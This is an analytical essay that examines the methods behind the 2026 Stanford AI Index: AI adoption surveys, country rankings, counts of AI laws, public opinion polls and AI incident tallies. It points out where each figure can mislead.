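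The US Census Bureau gets a much lower number. In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the share of businesses using AI was 24.6% for September 21 to October 4, 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to the consultancy Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The survey represents all US businesses with employees except farms, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data* (2026). The Bureau sends it every two weeks to about 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026).

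These results are very sensitive to wording. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". When it began asking about use in any business function, the share rose from about 10% to about 18%, as the economist Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment*. The 24.6% is the last figure from before October 19, 2026, when the Bureau, following an executive order, began asking about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI.

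A third survey produced a figure between the other two. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, and NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* describes it as representative. National results ranged from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States, according to the American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*.

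| Survey | Businesses covered | Period | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Respondents' organizations, 105 countries | June–July 2025 | 88% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | November 2025–January 2026 | 69% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | US firms only | November 2025–January 2026 | 78% |
| Census Bureau | US employers except farms | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| Census Bureau | US employers except farms | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
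| Census Bureau | US employers with at least 250 employees | Average of six surveys to early October 2026 | 40.7% |

Company size explains some of the difference. The Census figure gives a two-person plumbing business the same weight as a bank, and Willison calculated an average of 23.3% for firms with one to four employees, against 40.7% for those with at least 250. But even 40.7% is less than half of McKinsey's figure, which is more than a year older. The rest of the difference presumably comes from who takes part and what they are asked. The Census Bureau asks only about the previous two weeks, and the person who fills in the form may not know that colleagues use a chatbot.

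The Census figure is the most trustworthy of the three for the share of American businesses that use AI. McKinsey's 88% may fairly describe large companies with international operations, but the Index applies it to organizations in general. Neither number measures how much firms depend on AI. The executives in *Firm Data on AI* used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and about nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The Index lists this paper in the chapter's references.

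### Personal use

The Index highlights that generative AI reached 53% adoption in three years, spreading faster at first than home computers or the internet did. The same paragraph lists adoption in the United States as 28.3%, which ranks it 24th. Readers could easily conclude that 53% is a world average and that Americans are far behind.

Both numbers seem to describe the United States. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming got the 53% from a survey of people aged 18 to 64, and the chart compares it with US government surveys on computers and the internet. Elsewhere in the chapter, the Index cites the same researchers' finding that the share of US adults using generative AI rose from 48% to 56%.

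The 28.3% comes from usage data that Microsoft's products recorded automatically in the second half of 2025. Microsoft has to convert these records into a share of each country's population, which presumably means estimating use that it can't see. Surveys rely instead on people's memory and on their idea of what counts as AI. The two methods differ by 25 points, which is a good reason to doubt the exact level of either.

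Microsoft's data are more useful for comparing countries, provided that its coverage is similar in each. It would be wrong to use the 53% survey figure to move the United States up to third in this ranking, because a survey would probably raise other countries' figures too. The chapter's claim that the United States is in the lower half of the global ranking is also exaggerated, since the chart shows only the top 30. The United Arab Emirates is at 64.0% in the same chart, so the 54% in HAI's article on the release is probably wrong.

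The comparison with older technologies depends on the starting dates. The Index counts from 1981 for computers, when IBM released its PC, from 1995 for the internet, and from 2022 for generative AI, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Starting from earlier home computers would make the PC's spread look even slower. Generative AI also had a large advantage because people could use it at little or no cost on devices they already owned.

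### The Global AI Vibrancy Tool

The Index uses its Global AI Vibrancy Tool to turn many of these measures into a country ranking. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), a paper on the version relaunched that year, describes 42 indicators for 36 countries. The indicators include journal publications and total private investment. They are grouped into eight pillars, which Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024) lists as research and development, responsible AI, economy, education, diversity, policy and governance, public opinion, and infrastructure.

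A ranking of this kind puts the indicators on a common scale, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. According to Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, the default weights reflect what the AI Index team considers most important, and users can change them. Vanessa Parli of Stanford said in Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* that no other national AI index lets users do this.

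An invented example with two pillars shows how much the weights can matter. Country A scores 90 for economy and 30 for education, and country B scores 50 and 60. With equal weights, A wins by 60 to 55. With 30% on economy and 70% on education, B wins by 57 to 48. The order flips when the weight on economy falls below about 43%, and no data can show whether the correct weight is above or below that point.

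Modest changes to the weights probably wouldn't alter the top of the real ranking. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* gives scores of 78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China and 21.59 for India. Countries further down probably have closer scores, so their order should depend more on the weights. India had been fourth in the 2024 ranking, behind the United Kingdom.

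Changing the weights doesn't correct flaws in the indicators. If the private investment figure leaves out guidance funds, giving it more weight increases the omission's effect on the ranking. Several indicators may also measure much the same thing. A country with a lot of private investment will usually have many newly funded companies, so a ranking that includes both gives venture capital more influence than either weight alone.

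Stanford HAI's German-language release, *USA, China und Vereinigtes Königreich führen das globale KI Ranking*, explains that users can also choose between totals and figures per inhabitant. This choice can matter as much as the weights. In 2025, China ranked second in total private investment with $12.4 billion, and Israel ranked eighth with $3.6 billion. Per inhabitant, Israel received roughly $360 and China about $9.

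## How the Index tracks laws, public opinion and incidents

### National laws

No official register of AI laws exists, so the Index has to decide what counts as one and then go looking for it. In 2026 it changed its approach. The team now works with Digital Policy Alert, a project that monitors governments' digital policies, and covers only the G20 countries. In its appendix, Stanford HAI describes a search in four stages, nearly all of it automated:

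1. An AI agent operates a web browser and visits a fixed list of legislative websites. It searches each one for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "algorithm" in the local language, and saves the addresses of pages that seem to contain legislation.
2. Google's language model Gemini reads the text of each page. It judges whether the text is AI-relevant legislation and what type of document it is, such as a law, a regulation or a strategy paper. The pipeline discards documents that score below a set threshold.
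3. A language model reads the remaining documents more closely. It records which sectors and kinds of AI each one covers, which agency is responsible, and whether it is already law or still a proposal. It also notes the bill number, which helps to remove duplicates.
4. The model copies out the passages that support its classifications, so that people can check them against the source.

Members of the Index team then check every entry on the resulting list by hand. This removes documents misclassified as AI laws, but it can't recover laws missing from the list. Suppose the G20 countries have passed 100 AI laws. If the browser agent finds 80 of them and Gemini keeps 90% of those, 72 reach the reviewers, and the total will be 72 even if the reviewers make no mistakes.

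The pipeline can miss a law if its website isn't on the list, it uses none of the search terms, or Gemini scores it too low. The pipeline stores the address and result of every page it visits, so the team could recheck a sample of rejected pages to estimate how many laws Gemini misses, but the appendix reports no such test. To find out what the browser agent misses, the team would need an independent list of laws, perhaps from lawyers in a few of the countries.

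The totals for 2016 to 2025 add up to 96 laws. The United States passed 25, South Korea 17, France and Japan 10 each, and Italy 9. China has only one, although the policy chapter's timeline lists mandatory rules on labeling AI-generated content that Chinese regulators finalized in March 2025. A count of bills passed into law probably leaves such rules out. The European Union is a member of the G20 but has no bar in the chart, even though its AI Act applies in France, Germany and Italy.

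The American lead is easy to misread because, as Stanford HAI warns, the number of laws does not measure their significance, and a large bill with many AI provisions counts only once. Our World in Data repeats both warnings in *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), which republishes the figures. For example, the American Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, whether or not AI produced them, while a South Korean framework act sets the country's overall policy on AI. Each adds one to its country's total, and the United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI.

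The new figures aren't comparable with the old ones. For Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), the team searched legislatures' websites in more than 100 countries for the phrase "artificial intelligence". Limiting the older data to the G20 countries would remove the difference in coverage but not the difference in method. A phrase search picks up a budget law that mentions AI once, which Gemini may reject as irrelevant, and misses a law on "algorithms" that the new pipeline can find. Any change between an old figure for 2024 and a new one for 2025 could therefore come entirely from the method.

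The Index has applied the new method back to 2016 for G20 countries, so the old and new series don't need to be joined. For all other countries, the count of laws stops. The 2025 edition also counted mentions of AI in legislative proceedings in 75 countries, which rose 21.3% to 1,889 in 2024, but the 2026 chapter doesn't include this count.

The chapter's overview states that legislative activity "continued to grow at every level", but this looks doubtful for national laws. The yearly chart shows 11 new laws in 2025 on a scale that runs to 16, so at least one earlier year probably had more. Some laws from late 2025 may have been missing from the websites when the agent visited.

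### US state laws

The Index team does its own search for state laws, looking for "artificial intelligence" in the full text of bills on the websites of all 50 legislatures. It counts a law only if the phrase is still in the final version, which excludes bills that lost their AI provisions before they passed.

According to the appendix, the team then adds laws from a tracker run by the firm MultiState, even if they don't contain the phrase. But a footnote in the policy chapter says the count includes only laws that contain it. These statements can't both be right, and the difference could matter for laws on deepfakes, which may refer to "synthetic media" instead. According to the 2025 edition, 24 states had passed rules on deepfakes by 2024.

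States passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025. The previous edition counted 131 for 2024 and 49 for 2023, so growth slowed from 167% in 2024 to about 15% in 2025, unless the team has since revised the earlier figures. California passed 62 of the 416 state laws enacted since 2016, and Missouri and Rhode Island passed none.

The total combines laws with opposite aims. Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 targets discrimination by algorithms in decisions on hiring, housing and medical care. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 limits the government's power to restrict how people use computers, including for AI. Each counts as one law, so a high total doesn't mean that a state regulates AI strictly. The total can also include laws whose rules haven't taken effect. In 2025, Colorado postponed key compliance dates in its act to mid-2026.

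### Federal rules and hearings

To track federal regulations, the Index searches for "artificial intelligence" in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules and executive orders. It found 58 documents for 2025. The previous edition had 59 for 2024 and 25 for 2023.

Two rules from January 2025 show the weakness of a phrase search, which counts each as one AI regulation. The Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion put new export controls on advanced chips and on the weights, or parameters, of certain AI models, in a major attempt to control who could build powerful AI. The Justice Department's rule on sensitive personal data restricts transfers of Americans' data to certain countries. AI matters to that rule mainly because foreign governments could use AI to analyze the data, and the Index's summary of the rule doesn't mention AI. The Commerce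 Department's rule also stays in the 2025 count even though the Trump administration rescinded it that May.

The word "regulations" is misleading too, because 28 of the 58 documents came from the Executive Office of the President, including an executive order that told agencies to suspend or rescind actions taken under President Biden's AI order. Repealing AI rules can therefore raise the count of AI regulations. Federal policy turned sharply toward deregulation in 2025, but the count changed by only one.

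The Index uses a stricter method for congressional hearings. The team searches titles and descriptions for AI terms, then checks the results by hand and keeps only hearings whose central subject is AI. It found 107 hearings since 2017, with 425 witness appearances. The yearly number of witnesses grew from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025, which the Index describes as twentyfold growth, but it was 131 in 2023. Checking fifty-eight documents a year in the same way would not take long and would probably remove the Justice Department's rule.

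### Public opinion

The public opinion chapter consists of other organizations' surveys, mainly those of the market research company Ipsos and the Pew Research Center. Any problems with their samples or questions carry over into the Index. The appendix refers readers to Ipsos's own reports for the company's methods instead of describing them.

In spring 2025 Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries, mostly online. Nearly everyone in Sweden or Singapore has internet access, but an online sample in India, Indonesia or South Africa leaves out many poorer, older and rural people. The Index warns that in another online survey, by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, respondents in emerging economies may be younger, more urban and more educated than the population. It gives no such warning about the Ipsos results, though the same problem should apply.

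This affects one of the chapter's main findings, that people in Southeast Asia are unusually optimistic about AI. Suppose that 70% of a country's adults are online, and that 80% of those online and 50% of those offline are optimistic. An online poll would show 80% optimism, but the true share would be 71%. The finding would probably hold after a correction of this size. Singapore, where sampling is much less of a problem, is also among the most optimistic countries. The Melbourne researchers found that differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education, although those controls can't correct for leaving out people who are offline.

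Small changes over time deserve more suspicion. The share of people who say AI products make them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, dipped to 50% in 2024 and returned to 52% in 2025. The Index highlights this latest rise, but gives it as 2 points in one place and 3 in another. The set of countries surveyed has also changed over the years, and adding or dropping a few can move a 30-country average by that much.

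Differences in wording can have larger effects. Ipsos found that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI *responsibly*, the lowest share in any country it surveyed. In the same year, Pew found that 44% of Americans trust the United States to regulate AI *effectively*. Some of the 13-point difference may come from the samples, but people can also believe that a government can regulate AI and still doubt its motives.

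The chapter compares the views of AI experts with those of the public. In 2024, Pew asked 1,013 experts and 5,410 US adults what AI would do over the next 20 years. Among the experts, 73% expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. Pew asked separately whether AI would put people out of work, and the gap on that question was half as large.

| Expectation for the next 20 years | AI experts | US adults | Gap in points |
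|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% | 25 |
| AI will lead to more jobs | 19% | 5% | 14 |

Twice as many experts expected fewer jobs as expected more jobs. Someone can believe that AI will make work easier or more productive and also that fewer people will have work, so quoting only the 73% figure makes the experts sound much more optimistic about employment than they were.

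The choice of experts also matters. Pew surveyed experts in the United States who had written for or presented at AI-related conferences in 2023 or 2024 and who said their work related to AI. They know the technology far better than most people do, but many of them earn their living from it, and Pew didn't require any knowledge of labor markets. A panel of labor economists might have answered quite differently. The 50-point gap shows that people who work on AI see its effects on jobs differently from everyone else, but it doesn't show which group is right.

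One of the chapter's highlights also combines the views of two groups of experts as if they were one. According to the highlight, experts were less pessimistic than the public about job losses but expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the public estimated 10%. The views on job losses come from the conference participants Pew surveyed, and the forecast comes from a separate panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

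### AI incidents

The reported rise in AI incidents, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, is based on the AI Incident Database, a public collection that began in 2020. Anyone can submit a case, usually with a news report, and human editors decide whether to accept it. The event must have caused harm or nearly done so, and AI's role must have been large enough to meet the database's threshold. Stanford HAI notes that manual review improves the records but slows additions, and that coverage is skewed toward English-language media and prominent cases.

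A single incident can be of almost any size. The Index's examples for 2025 include antisemitic output from xAI's chatbot Grok and a wave of scams in which fraudsters used deepfake videos to impersonate the Chinese actor Jin Dong. The Index describes the scams as one case, although they had many victims. AI's role can also be unclear, as in another example, a group of fake websites that imitated the bankrupt retailer Joann Fabrics. The Index cites experts who say AI makes this kind of fraud easier, but gives no direct evidence that these scammers used AI.

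Even with perfect records, the count would not be a rate of harm. It is roughly the product of three quantities:

reported incidents = amount of AI use × harmful events per use × share of those events that enter the database

The count rose by 55% in 2025. If AI use grew by 30% and the share of events that entered the database grew by 20%, the count would rise by 56% without AI becoming more dangerous per use. Use certainly grew in 2025, and press attention probably did too. But harm may also have grown faster than the count. Many harmful events never reach the press, for example because a company quietly corrects a bad decision or the victim doesn't know that AI was involved.

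A survey that the Index ran with McKinsey comes closer to measuring a rate. The share of organizations that reported an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organizations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. It seems that incidents became more frequent at affected organizations but didn't spread to more organizations. The survey covers only incidents that managers know about and are willing to report, and it has no responses from China.

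The trend is also hard to read because the database's editors keep adding incidents from past years, as Epoch AI does with older models, so the latest year tends to look too low. The comparison between 2024 and 2025 may be fairer than most, because the Index had already published the 2024 figure of 233 a year earlier. If it reused that number, both totals were counted soon after the year they describe and should be about equally incomplete.

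There is a good case for keeping the count despite these problems, because each entry documents an event that others can study. A company planning a chatbot can look up how similar products have failed, and a regulator can learn about a new type of fraud long before official statistics cover it. The Index says it keeps the AI Incident Database as its main source because the records are reliable and stable. That justifies using the database to study cases more than it justifies treating the yearly total as a measure of danger.

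The Index also reports figures from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to collect incidents from news in many languages. The monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025. Its recent average of 326 a month would come to about 3,900 a year, nearly 11 times the database's 2025 total. The monitor's count is higher even though the OECD, unlike the database, classes near misses as "hazards" rather than incidents. Its coverage of more languages probably explains much of the difference, but the software may also count some events twice or be wrong about whether AI was involved.

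The Index points out that both sources show a sharp increase. The rise is therefore less likely to come only from the habits of one group of editors or from the English-language press. But both sources depend on the news, so the increase could still reflect journalists becoming more interested in stories about AI going wrong.
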